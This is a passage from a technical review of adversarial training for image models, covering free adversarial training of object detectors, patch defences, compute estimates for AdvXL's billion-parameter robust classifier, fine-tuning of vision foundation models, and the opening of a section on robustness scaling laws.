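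Their explanation is that a perturbation grows as it passes through the layers, so it is best to suppress it early. To test this, they split a ResNet-50 classifier into two halves with roughly equal parameter counts and adversarially trained one half while freezing the other. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with ε = 4, training the early half gave 38.6% accuracy under PGD, and training the late half gave 9.9%. The experiment used a classifier, but a detector's backbone also comes before its head.

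### One backward pass for two updates

Full PGD training would have multiplied the cost of this recipe, so Li and colleagues used the "free" method that Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019 for classifiers, with the detection loss in place of the classification loss. It works as follows:

1. Before training starts, set the perturbation δ to zero.
2. Take a batch of images, add δ, run the detector and compute the loss.
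3. Run one backward pass, which gives the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the image.
4. Update the weights with the first gradient to lower the loss.
5. Move δ by ε in the direction of the sign of the second gradient, to raise the loss, and cut it back to the budget.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on the same batch until it has had m passes, then go on to the next batch without resetting δ.

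One backward pass is enough to compute the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, because it works layer by layer from the loss back towards the image. Once it has computed the gradients for the first layer's weights, one more small calculation gives the gradient for the pixels. Ordinary training skips that calculation because it doesn't use the pixel gradient.

Each of the m passes, or replays, is therefore both an attack step and a training step. *SORA* (2026), a study of fast adversarial training that still uses the free method as a baseline, counts them the same way. To limit total compute, the algorithm divides the number of epochs by m. With m = 4 and a nominal 24 epochs, the detector goes through the dataset six times and trains on each batch four times in a row, which gives as many weight updates as 24 ordinary epochs.

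The perturbations are cruder than those of PGD. Each replay attacks slightly different weights, since step 4 has just changed them, and each new batch begins with a perturbation left over from other images. Each perturbation step is also as large as the whole budget, the same coarse setting that made the old robustness tests too easy. A large step makes more sense in training than in testing, because with only four steps per batch, steps of ε/4 might barely reach the edge of the budget before the batch changed.

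The results suggest that the crudeness does little harm. These are the AP50 scores of Faster R-CNN on VOC with ε = 8, where the last two columns are attacks on the classification loss and the localisation loss:

| Training method | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, m = 2 | 75.7 | 25.7 | 45.9 |
| Free, m = 4 | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |
| Free, m = 6 | 64.7 | 31.1 | 49.7 |
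| PGD, ten steps | 68.9 | 32.4 | 51.3 |

With four replays, the free method comes within a point of ten-step PGD on all three scores. Going from two replays to four lowers clean AP50 by 6 points and raises AP50 under the classification attack by 6.5. Six replays are worse than four on every score, probably because the detector then makes only four passes through the data. Li and colleagues tuned the number of replays only in this setup, and the best number may well differ for a larger detector or dataset.

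### What "20×" means

Li and colleagues write in the main text that full PGD training "requires 20× training time". Their appendix shows that this is a multiple of the standard detection schedule of 12 epochs. Both detectors in this comparison trained on the 2× schedule, or 24 epochs. Li and colleagues multiply those 24 epochs by the ten attack steps to get the equivalent of 240 ordinary epochs, or 20×. The free method takes about 2×, so full PGD training takes about ten times as long.

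That figure counts passes rather than measured time, and it leaves out the weight update. The K + 1 rule would give 22×, and counting an attack step as two-thirds of a training step would give about 15×. Full PGD training would then take 8 to 11 times as much compute as the free method.

Computing a full attack can take up most of a detector's training time. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports timings for a different kind of training, which uses adversarial examples to remove backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model). On one H100, a data-centre graphics card, computing the perturbations took 85% to 99% of the time per batch for FCOS, DINO and YOLOv5. Those shares mean that a batch takes between nearly 7 and 100 times as long as it would without the attack. Some of that time may go on matching predictions to a chosen object, which this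 attack also requires, rather than on computing gradients. The attack took a smaller share of the time for DINO than for the two convolutional detectors, so a more complex detector need not have a higher relative overhead.

The 2× figure for the free method also excludes the backbone's adversarial pre-training. Most adversarial training on ImageNet uses two or three PGD steps, which Li and colleagues estimate takes three or four times as much compute as ordinary pre-training. They call the robust backbone "almost free" because several groups have published theirs, and one backbone can serve many detectors. This applies only to architectures that someone has already adversarially trained. When Li and colleagues added a few layers to a standard backbone, they had to run the adversarial pre-training themselves.

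Li and colleagues suggest that the free method could also reduce the compute needed for adversarial pre-training to that of ordinary pre-training, but they did not try it. In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues had used the method to train an ImageNet classifier with 40% accuracy against PGD attacks in two days on four P100 graphics cards, or 192 GPU-hours. It is still an open question whether a backbone trained this way would work as well in a detector as the ones Li and colleagues downloaded.

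### Backbone against head

On COCO, Li and colleagues trained three detectors that share little besides the backbone: Faster R-CNN, FCOS and the transformer-based DN-DETR. They used a budget of ε = 4. The table gives AP50 under the classification attack for adversarially trained versions with different backbones.

| Detector | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust ConvNeXt-T | Deeper ConvNeXt-T, smaller head |
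|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 18.6 | 25.5 | 32.4 | 33.3 |
| FCOS | 17.7 | 25.2 | 31.7 | 33.3 |
| DN-DETR | 18.4 | 27.7 | 32.0 | 32.8 |

Within each column, the three detectors are never more than 2.5 points apart, but the differences between backbones are larger. Switching from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network with about as many parameters, raised the detectors' scores by 4.3 to 6.9 points. ConvNeXt-T also has higher robust accuracy on ImageNet, at 48.8% under AutoAttack compared with 36.4% for ResNet-50.

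Some of that gain comes from how the backbone was trained. Li and colleagues also tried a ConvNeXt-T from another group, with the same design but a robust accuracy of 44.4%. Detectors built on it scored 2.2 to 3.1 points lower under attack. Anyone comparing a small robust detector with a large one would need to rule out differences in backbone training before attributing a difference in robustness to size.

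The study changes the amount of computation in the backbone only in the last column. Li and colleagues moved some of the detector's capacity from the head to the backbone, which seemed to matter more. They increased the third stage of ConvNeXt-T from nine blocks to twelve. In exchange, they cut the channels in the heads of Faster R-CNN and FCOS from 256 to 192 and the encoder layers of DN-DETR from six to three.

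| Detector | Backbone parameters (millions) | Total parameters (millions) | Total operations (billion FLOPs) | Clean AP50 | AP50 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 27.6 → 31.2 | 45.3 → 38.5 | 209.1 → 169.7 | 55.4 → 56.5 | 32.4 → 33.3 |
| FCOS | 27.6 → 31.2 | 35.8 → 36.0 | 210.0 → 173.4 | 53.8 → 55.0 | 31.7 → 33.3 |
| DN-DETR | 27.6 → 31.2 | 47.8 → 47.2 | 103.4 → 114.2 | 52.0 → 53.0 | 32.0 → 32.8 |

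All three detectors became more robust, and Faster R-CNN did so with 15% fewer parameters. They also ran slightly faster on the same graphics card. So a detector's total number of parameters is a poor guide to its robustness, which also depends on which part of the detector the parameters are in.

But the gains are small, at 0.8 to 1.6 points, and clean AP50 rose by about as much. The share of clean AP50 that the detectors kept under attack rose by only 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Most of the improvement may therefore come from better detection in general. The experiment also changed the backbone and the head together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the deeper backbone.

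This study also provides little evidence about large detectors. Its backbones have about 23 to 31 million parameters, and a 13% increase in one of them still leaves it far smaller than the largest detectors attacked with AFOG.

Even the best of these detectors lose about 40% of their AP50 at ε = 4, half the perturbation budget of the VOC tests. They do worst on small objects. By COCO's stricter scoring, average precision under attack with the robust ResNet-50 was only 5% to 6% on small objects, compared with 22% to 27% on large ones. Most of the errors were missed objects and patches of background mistaken for objects.

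### Extending the recipe to patches

A detector that resists faint noise over the whole image may still fail against a patch. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors against both in *PBCAT*, a follow-up from the same group at Tsinghua University. During training, each object's box has a 50% chance of receiving a patch at a random position. The method divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where changes should do the most damage. It then adds a perturbation of up to 4 levels to the whole image.

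Older patch training for classifiers tried several positions for each patch and kept the most damaging one, which takes a forward pass for every candidate. Detectors handle many objects per image, which would multiply the number of passes. PBCAT gets the gradients for all positions from one backward pass and uses the free method with eight replays, so it again needs close to the same compute as ordinary training.

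The tests used Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 and attackers who knew the defence. One of the attacks, AdvTexture, covers a person's clothes with an adversarial pattern. It reduced the ordinary detector's AP50 for people to 0.2%. With ten defences that did not rely on adversarial training, AP50 was at most 6.0%. It was 30.5% with the earlier adversarial training recipe of Li and colleagues, even though that training did not include patches, and 60.2% with PBCAT. Clean AP50 on the same kind of scenes was 86.4% for the ordinary detector and 92.5% for both adversarially trained detectors.

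Robustness to noise does not always carry over like this. DN-DETR trained with the earlier recipe had an AP50 of 0.0% against AdvTexture. Against AdvPatch, a printed-style patch, ordinary FCOS scored 53.9%, while the version trained against noise scored only 29.9%. PBCAT raised the DN-DETR score to 16.8% and the FCOS score to 58.0%. *LipSSD* (2026), which tests adversarial training alongside a different defence, warns that such training usually depends on one attack, budget and loss, and may not transfer to unseen attacks or architectures, as the results for these two detectors show.

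PBCAT also found that training with much larger patches made the detector less robust, even against patches. It speculates that the detector had too little capacity, or that large patches hid too much of the object for it to learn from. Repeating the experiment with a larger backbone would help distinguish these explanations, but PBCAT reports no such test.

### Training on ready-made attacks

In 2026, Winter and colleagues instead perturbed the VOC2007 training images in advance with the attacks from their benchmark, then fine-tuned YOLOv3 for 50 epochs and Faster R-CNN for 20 on the perturbed images. The table gives YOLOv3's mAP at 50% overlap for the most informative combinations of the mislabelling attacks CAA and EBAD and the feature attack OSFD.

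| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA (ε = 30) | EBAD (ε = 50) | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original detector) | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| CAA (ε = 30) | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| EBAD (ε = 50) | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD (ε = 50) | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

Detectors trained on one attack remained vulnerable to the others. Of the adversarially trained detectors in the table, the one trained on OSFD was the weakest against strong EBAD images, and the one trained on EBAD was the weakest against OSFD. Training on a mixture of the two fixed both weaknesses but lowered clean mAP by 2.8 points. The effect was larger for Faster R-CNN. After training on EBAD alone, it scored 33.7% against OSFD images made on Faster R-CNN. After training on the same mixture, it scored 65.8% against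 those images and 62.1% against EBAD.

These scores are far better than the 32.2% that Li and colleagues reached, but the test was probably easier. A strict test computes new perturbations on the finished model. Winter and colleagues tested the retrained detectors on "the same set of attacks" as before and do not say whether they recomputed the perturbations for the new weights.

Several of their results suggest that the perturbations in the test images no longer matched the retrained detectors. After training on OSFD, YOLOv3 scored 73.9% on images perturbed by a weaker version of CAA and 73.5% on clean ones. An attack computed on the new weights should not raise the score. Fine-tuning on clean images alone also raised mAP under EBAD at ε = 10 from 22.0% to 48.7%. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the closer match between training and test photographs, but perturbations made for the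 old weights would also become less effective after fine-tuning. AARD's failure shows how much results can change when someone attacks the defended model itself. Until someone attacks these retrained detectors directly, the mixture is best seen as protection against known attacks.

In the same experiments, Winter and colleagues measured how long those attacks take per image on a TITAN RTX, a 2018 graphics card. The last two columns extend their figures to COCO's 118,287 training images, assuming that a COCO image takes as long as a VOC one.

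| Attack | Seconds per image | COCO once (GPU-hours) | COCO in each of 24 epochs (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | 17 | about 560 | about 13,400 |
| OSFD | 44 | about 1,450 | about 34,700 |
| CAA | 84 | about 2,760 | about 66,200 |

Perturbing COCO once with OSFD would take one such card 60 days. Recomputing the perturbations in every epoch, as strict adversarial training requires, would take nearly four years. A newer card would be faster, and the work is easy to split across many cards, but the free method needs no separate attack time.

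Perturbing a smaller share of the training images would reduce the compute needed. Winter and colleagues advise against this because a detector's score against OSFD fell from 53.0% to 23.0% when only 25% of its training images were perturbed with CAA. The drop was much smaller when the training images were perturbed with OSFD. With a quarter of them perturbed, YOLOv3 scored 64.1% instead of 69.1% against OSFD, and 56.3% instead of 65.1% against CAA at ε = 30. Perturbing only a quarter of the images saves three-quarters of the attack time, which might be a reasonable trade-off on a dataset the size of COCO.

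### No GPU-hours for a large detector

Published training times for robust detectors are scarce, and all concern small models. Li and colleagues ran their COCO experiments on eight RTX 3090 cards but don't report how long training took. *PBCAT* reports that their recipe took 34 hours for Faster R-CNN, 26 for FCOS and 32 for DN-DETR, all with ResNet-50. Newer defences also use small models. *AdROD* (2026) trains an extra network that generates varied weights for a detector's backbone and neck, so that an attacker can't prepare for one fixed model. Training took about 10 hours on one Quadro 8000 card, with a small YOLO model as the main detector.

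A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no adversarially trained detector with a backbone as large as Swin-L or ViT-L, and therefore no GPU-hour figures for training one. One reason may be the shortage of robust backbones to start from. *PBCAT* left out even the YOLO series because pre-training a robust backbone for it was beyond the scope of the study.

The closest match is a detector that had to be robust for a different purpose. Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Detail*, wanted to find injuries that fast MRI scans can blur away, and needed a detector whose gradients correspond to meaningful changes in the image. They took ViTDet, which has a plain vision transformer as its backbone, and fine-tuned that backbone g with the objective

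$$\min_{\phi} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le r} \left\| g_\phi(x_i+\delta) - g_{\text{org}}(x_i) \right\|_2^2$$

The attack searches for the perturbation that moves the features furthest from those the original, frozen backbone produces on the clean image, and training moves them back toward those clean features. The method needs no labels or boxes. Training ran for 20,000 steps of 16 ImageNet images each (320,000 in total) at a resolution of 640 pixels. This is a modest amount of training, so the method might make a large backbone robust with little compute. But Morshuis and colleagues report neither the backbone's size nor the GPU-hours, and they did not test the detector against attacks.

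The nearest compute figures for adversarially training a large backbone alone come from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports adversarial training of two sizes of CLIP's vision transformer on ImageNet. ViT-B/16 took about 10 hours on one A100, and ViT-L/14 took about six days on four, or 576 GPU-hours. The larger model has three to four times as many parameters but took about 58 times as many GPU-hours. It also processes more image patches because they are smaller, but the added computation is hardly enough to explain the gap. The two runs probably differed in other settings, so the ratio can't be used as a general rule for how compute grows with model size.

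Under the recipe of Li and colleagues, training a large robust detector with the free method should take about as much compute as training it normally. Adversarial pre-training of the backbone would add three or four times the compute of its ordinary pre-training, unless an existing, very large robust classifier could be used instead. These rough estimates assume that four replays are enough for a large model, as they were for ResNet-50, which nobody appears to have tested.

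## Adversarial training of very large image classifiers

Several groups have adversarially trained large image classifiers, but nobody seems to have published a robust detector with a very large backbone. Classifiers are easier to scale up because each training image needs only a label or a caption, not boxes, and a 224-pixel input takes far less compute than the 640 pixels or more that most detectors use. Results are also easier to compare, because most groups measure robust accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 4 under AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, runs this test on 5,000 validation images.

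Once trained, a large image model can serve as a detector's backbone. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a detector with 100 million trainable parameters on a frozen backbone, and reports a new best result on COCO. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a frozen robust backbone gave a small detector most of its robustness. If both results hold for large robust backbones, one compute-intensive training run could serve many detectors.

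Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the largest adversarial training run on an image classifier with published details so far in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Their method, AdvXL, produced a robust vision transformer, ViT-g/14, with 1,013 million parameters. This is about the size of the EVA version of DINO, the largest detector attacked with AFOG. The largest earlier robust classifiers had about 200 million parameters, and Singh, Croce and Hein plotted robust accuracy against size only up to about 110 million in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023).

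### Small images first, large images last

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a token, and its compute grows roughly with the number of tokens. The "14" in ViT-g/14 is the width of a patch in pixels. An 84-pixel image gives 6 × 6 = 36 tokens and a 224-pixel image gives 16 × 16 = 256, about seven times as many. AdvXL therefore does nearly all its training on tiny images with a short attack:

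| Stage | Images processed | Image size (pixels) | Tokens per image | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.12 billion | 84 | 36 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning | 38.4 million | 224 | 256 | 3 |
| Final fine-tuning | 6.4 million | 336 | 576 | 3 |

The first stage uses DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion web images, so the model trains on each image about four times. These images have captions instead of class labels. The model learns to match each image to its own caption among all the captions in the batch, and the attack tries to break the match. For image i, with image features h^I and caption features h^T, the loss in one direction is

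$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(h^I_i \cdot h^T_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(h^I_i \cdot h^T_j/\tau)}$$

where τ sets how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The full loss averages this with the same expression for finding the image from the caption. Suppose a batch has three captions, the similarities are 0.3 for the right one and 0.1 for the other two, and τ is 0.1. The right caption gets a probability of 79% and the loss is 0.24. If a perturbation lowers the first similarity to 0.1, all three captions become equally likely and the loss rises to 1.10.

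The text model that encodes the captions is already trained and stays frozen, so it adds little compute. Its size made almost no difference to robust accuracy, which was 62.2%, 62.2% and 62.3% with three sizes of text model.

Wang and colleagues tested each shortcut on ViT-B/16, a model with 86 million parameters, using ImageNet alone. They measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

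| Pre-training images | Compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 1.0× | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| 160 pixels | 0.5× | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| 112 pixels | 0.25× | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 96 pixels | 0.18× | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| 224 pixels, a random 75% of patches removed | 0.25× | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking the images to 112 pixels cut compute by three-quarters and lowered robust accuracy by 2 points. Removing patches at random cut compute by the same amount but lowered robust accuracy by 8 points, probably because shrinking, unlike removing patches, keeps a rough view of the whole image.

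A weak attack was enough in pre-training. One, two and three PGD steps gave 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% robust accuracy, although three steps took twice as much compute as one. The number of steps mattered more in fine-tuning, where going from one to three raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%. Without fine-tuning at full resolution, the model pre-trained at 112 pixels reached only 39.3% robust accuracy.

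These shortcuts do not suit every backbone. Swin transformers, which several large detectors use, compute attention within windows of 7 by 7 positions. A 112-pixel image leaves only 3 by 3 positions in the last stage, so Wang and colleagues could not train a Swin model this way without changing its design. The plain vision transformers they trained instead would work in a detector such as ViTDet.

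### An estimate of the compute for ViT-g/14

A transformer does about two operations per parameter and token in a forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and about four in a backward pass. The first stage needs three such pairs of passes for each image, two for the attack and one for the weight update. This gives an estimate of

$$6 \times (1.013\times10^{9}) \times 36 \times (5.12\times10^{9}) \times 3 \approx 3.4\times10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

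The factors are operations, parameters, tokens per image, images and pairs of passes. The two later stages need four pairs of passes per image and add about 0.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 9% of the 3.7 × 10²¹ total.

The estimate is probably a little high, because it counts each attack step as a full training step. If an attack step takes two-thirds of the compute of a training step, the first stage takes 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), a study of small images, puts a training iteration with a ten-step attack at 9 times an ordinary one, which is also below the 11 times given by the K + 1 rule.

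Wang and colleagues report 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the whole run, about a sixth of this estimate. They seem to count one operation per parameter and token for each pair of passes, since the same count reproduces their figures for ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16. Multiplying their figure by six gives 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, within about 3% of the estimate. The two counts therefore agree on the amount of arithmetic, but neither measures how long the run took.

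The paper gives no chip count or training time, only that training at this scale takes "on the order of thousands of TPU/GPU-days". An A100 graphics card peaks at 312 trillion operations per second at the usual training precision. If it sustained 40% of that, 3.7 × 10²¹ FLOP would take about 340 days on one card (8,200 GPU-hours), well below "thousands" of days. At 2,000 days, each chip would have averaged only 21 trillion operations per second, which is plausible for older chips. The quoted figure may also describe the compute needed without the savings, so it can't confirm or rule out the FLOP estimate.

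Wang and colleagues say that training on all 5.12 billion samples at full resolution with strong attacks would take about 20 times as much compute as their method. Their way of counting gives a similar ratio, 19, for 336-pixel images with three attack steps, but about 8 for 224-pixel images, the usual size for this test.

### Robust accuracy with a billion parameters

The table compares the two largest AdvXL models with the best earlier ones, all under AutoAttack. The last two columns show results for attacks that limit the perturbation's overall Euclidean size (L2) or the sum of its absolute changes (L1), rather than the change per pixel. Both AdvXL models were trained only against attacks with the per-pixel limit.

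| Model | Parameters (millions) | Compute relative to Swin-L | Clean | Robust, ε = 4 | Robust, L2 | Robust, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | 198 | 0.3, without pre-training | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| Swin-L | 197 | 1 | 78.9% | 59.6% | not given | not given |
| ViT-H/14, AdvXL | about 632 | 7.5 | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| ViT-g/14, AdvXL | 1,013 | 12 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

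Wang and colleagues list ViT-H/14 with 304 million parameters, but that is the size of ViT-L, and their compute figures fit only the usual 632 million for ViT-H/14.

ViT-g/14 scored 11.4 points higher than Swin-L on the standard test, and its lead was even larger on the two kinds of attack that were absent from its training. ViT-H/14 had most of the same gain. ViT-g/14 took 60% more compute than ViT-H/14 and scored 1.2 points higher, or 60 of the 5,000 test images, with no change in clean accuracy.

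AdvXL's clean accuracy of 83.9% is unusually high for a robust model. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, finds that the ten most robust ImageNet models on its list average 77.9%. The median ordinary model trained without extra data reaches 82.5%, and the best reaches 91.0%. AdvXL exceeds that median, though it used a billion extra images.

### Model size against training data

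ViT-g/14 differs from Swin-L in size, data, architecture and length of training, so the 11.4-point difference cannot be attributed to size alone. Smaller runs by Wang and colleagues come closer to separating these factors. The next table lists each change and the resulting gain in robust accuracy, measured under AutoAttack for ViT-g/14 and under 20-step PGD for the rest. Sample counts are for the first stage.

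| What changed | Training data | Gain (points) | Gain per 100 million added | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B to ViT-L (86 to 304 million parameters) | ImageNet | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| ViT-L to ViT-H (304 to 632 million parameters) | ImageNet | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| ViT-L to ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| ViT-H to ViT-g (632 to 1,013 million parameters) | DataComp-1B | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
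| ViT-L, 256 to 789 million samples | ImageNet-21K | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| ViT-L, 789 million to 2.56 billion samples | ImageNet-21K, then LAION-400M | 3.9 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| ViT-H, 789 million to 5.12 billion samples | ImageNet-21K, then DataComp-1B | 7.7 | 0.2 | 2.9 |

Doubling either the number of parameters or the number of training samples roughly doubles the training compute, so gain per doubling is a fairer comparison than gain per hundred million parameters or samples. Beyond ViT-L, each doubling of model size added almost nothing on ImageNet, which has only 1.28 million images, and about 2 points on the larger datasets. In an earlier preprint, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), ViT-H was 0.2 points worse than ViT-L on ImageNet.

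On ImageNet-21K, each doubling of training samples gained ViT-L 1.4 points, less than the 2.1 points from moving to ViT-H. The last two rows show larger gains of 2.3 and 2.9 points per doubling, but in those rows the dataset also changed to a larger and more varied one. Variety helps by itself, since adding ImageNet-21K, with about 13 million images, raised ViT-L's robust accuracy by 1.4 points with the same number of training samples.

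Two runs with nearly equal compute illustrate the trade-off between model size and data. ViT-H trained on 789 million samples from ImageNet-21K and reached 60.5%. ViT-L, with half the parameters, trained on 2.56 billion samples from LAION-400M and reached 62.2% with only about 9% more compute. With a fixed amount of compute, it would have been better to train on more data than to use the larger model. A larger model also needs more compute every time it runs.

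Training data also affects how well models without adversarial training resist ordinary image damage such as noise and blur. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), CLIP's ViT-L/14 had an average failure rate of 28.9% on damaged ImageNet photographs after training on one set of 400 million images, and 21.7% after training on DataComp-1B.

Architecture and training recipe can affect robustness more than either model size or data. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) lists two robust versions of Swin-B, one from 2022 with 38.3% robust accuracy and one from 2023 with 56.2%. This 18-point difference between models of the same size is larger than any gain in the table above. A ResNet-50 trained with the software toolkit *EasyRobust* (2025) was 6.3 points more robust than one trained with the free method. This gives less reason for Li and colleagues' hope that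 the free method could also reduce the compute needed to pre-train the backbone.

The best architecture may change with scale, so comparing small models may not show which design is best for a large one. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 1.7 points on ImageNet, but ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L by 3.7 points with LAION-400M added to the training data.

### Records since AdvXL

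In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, the highest published figure and slightly above AdvXL's. They added images from a generative model and also studied larger classifiers. The loss oscillated during training, which led the model to overfit to the attacks, and they propose ways to dampen the oscillation.

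The abstract credits both synthetic data and model size but states neither the number of parameters nor the compute, so the gain per parameter or per sample can't be calculated from it. The 0.54-point lead over ViT-g/14 is also tiny, amounting to 27 images on a test of 5,000.

Neither result appears in RobustBench's collection of downloadable models, at least in the copy stored by the software index ecosyste.ms in February 2026. The top ImageNet entry there is a Swin-L with 59.68%, followed by the older Swin-L with 59.56%. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, describes ImageNet entries of up to 64%, so a better model may have been added since. That model can't be AdvXL, because no robust model in that comparison has a clean accuracy above about 81.5%. The top of RobustBench's list is therefore several points below the state of the art.

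The AdvXL weights for ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 are nonetheless available in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), the code repository of UCSC-VLAA, the Santa Cruz group behind the method. A team that wanted a large robust detector could start from these weights and skip the pre-training. It would still have to test whether robustness learned at 84 to 336 pixels holds at the image sizes detectors use.

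### Fine-tuning vision foundation models

An option that takes less compute is to adversarially fine-tune a large general-purpose model that has already been trained normally. Normal training alone offers no protection. In *Beyond Classification* (2025), DINOv2 performed well under blur and JPEG compression, but a plain PGD attack ruined its performance on every measure.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, fine-tuned two mid-sized DINOv3 models on ImageNet at ε = 4. They tried two additions. One was 4 million synthetic images from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The other uses a diffusion model's internal features h_diff as a guide:

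$$L = L_{\text{AT}} - \lambda \cos\left(g(h(x+\delta)),\, h_{\text{diff}}\right)$$

Here L_AT is the usual adversarial training loss, h(x + δ) denotes the classifier's features for the perturbed image, and g is a small network that converts them to the diffusion model's format. The second term pushes the classifier's features toward those of the diffusion model. The diffusion model is used only during training, so the classifier runs at its normal speed afterward.

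| Training | ConvNeXt-B, clean | ConvNeXt-B, robust | ViT-B/16, clean | ViT-B/16, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 71.9% | 49.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| With diffusion features | 74.5% | 51.8% | 76.2% | 53.0% |
| With synthetic images | 74.4% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 54.9% |
| With both | 76.3% | 56.4% | 76.9% | 55.5% |

The synthetic images added 4.9 points for ConvNeXt-B and 3.3 for ViT-B/16, or about 1 point per million images. AdvXL's ViT-H gained 7.7 points from a dataset of 1.3 billion images, which is far less per image, though it started from a higher score. It may therefore be better to start by adding a few million well-chosen images than a billion from the web.

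But some synthetic images may help because they resemble the test images. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) found that synthetic training data helps most on the test images that most resemble it, and that training on the 1% of synthetic images most similar to the test set could match training on all of them. If this applies to ImageNet too, part of the gain would disappear on new photographs, and the record of 71.54% might be inflated for the same reason.

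Starting from DINOv3 gave no great advantage either. The 2023 ConvNeXt-B in RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 55.8% when trained without synthetic images, compared with 49.4% for the fine-tuned DINOv3 model in the first row. The training recipes differ, and the 2023 run made about 300 passes over ImageNet. Still, good features from normal training evidently don't replace a long adversarial run.

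Updating only a small part of the model saves little compute in adversarial training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, which mainly reduces memory use. *Hyper adversarial tuning for boosting adversarial robustness* (2026) notes that adversarial tuning of this kind still struggles to match the accuracy of full fine-tuning. The attack also takes as much compute as before, because each attack step must run forwards and backwards through the whole network. If an attack step takes two units of compute and a full training step takes three, a two-step attack plus a full update takes seven. LoRA cuts the update to about two units and the total to six, a saving of 14%. With ten attack steps, the saving falls to about 4%.

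Fine-tuning a backbone can also disrupt the components that rely on it. PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images, has a frozen image encoder, and *Dithering Defense* points out that adversarially training the encoder would mean retraining the whole model. A detector's head also depends on its backbone, but it is much smaller and takes much less compute to retrain. The objective that Morshuis and colleagues used for ViTDet, which pulls the features of perturbed images towards the original features of the clean images, might avoid much of this retraining.

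Defences that leave the backbone unchanged avoid this problem, but a larger backbone can then reduce robustness. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) added a defence to a system that uses DINOv2 features to find faults in manufactured goods. Under a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 8, the smallest backbone, with 22 million parameters, was the most robust, and those with 86 and 304 million scored 6 to 13 points lower at recognising faulty items. The study suggests that deeper backbones amplify small changes in the image. Earlier work had found the smallest DINOv2 model best for this task even on clean images, so part of the gap is unrelated to attacks.

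## Scaling laws for adversarial training

AdvXL's ImageNet results come from a small number of runs, many of which changed several things at once. A scaling law, by contrast, is a curve fitted to dozens or hundreds of training runs, and it predicts a model's robustness from its number of parameters, training data and compute. It can help researchers decide whether to use compute on a larger model or on more images, and estimate how much compute a further gain would require.

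The two main studies of scaling laws for adversarial training on images date from 2023 and 2024. Both train WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks. WRN-70-16, for example, has 70 layers and 16 times as many channels as the basic design. The studies use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes, and report the accuracy of their best models under AutoAttack at ε = 8.

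### The theoretical case for size

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues gave a geometric reason for expecting that a robust classifier must be larger than an ordinary one. A simple boundary may be enough to separate the training images, but a robust classifier also has to keep every permitted perturbation of each image on the correct side, which takes a more complicated boundary.

Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size by training a tiny network on handwritten digits and repeatedly doubling its size. The smallest version had two filters in its first layer and four in its second. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could teach them to tell the digits apart. As the networks grew, their loss on perturbed images fell. On CIFAR-10, a network ten times as wide as the standard one reached 45.8% accuracy under 20 PGD steps. Larger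 networks without adversarial training were also more resistant, but Mądry and colleagues report this only for single-step attacks.

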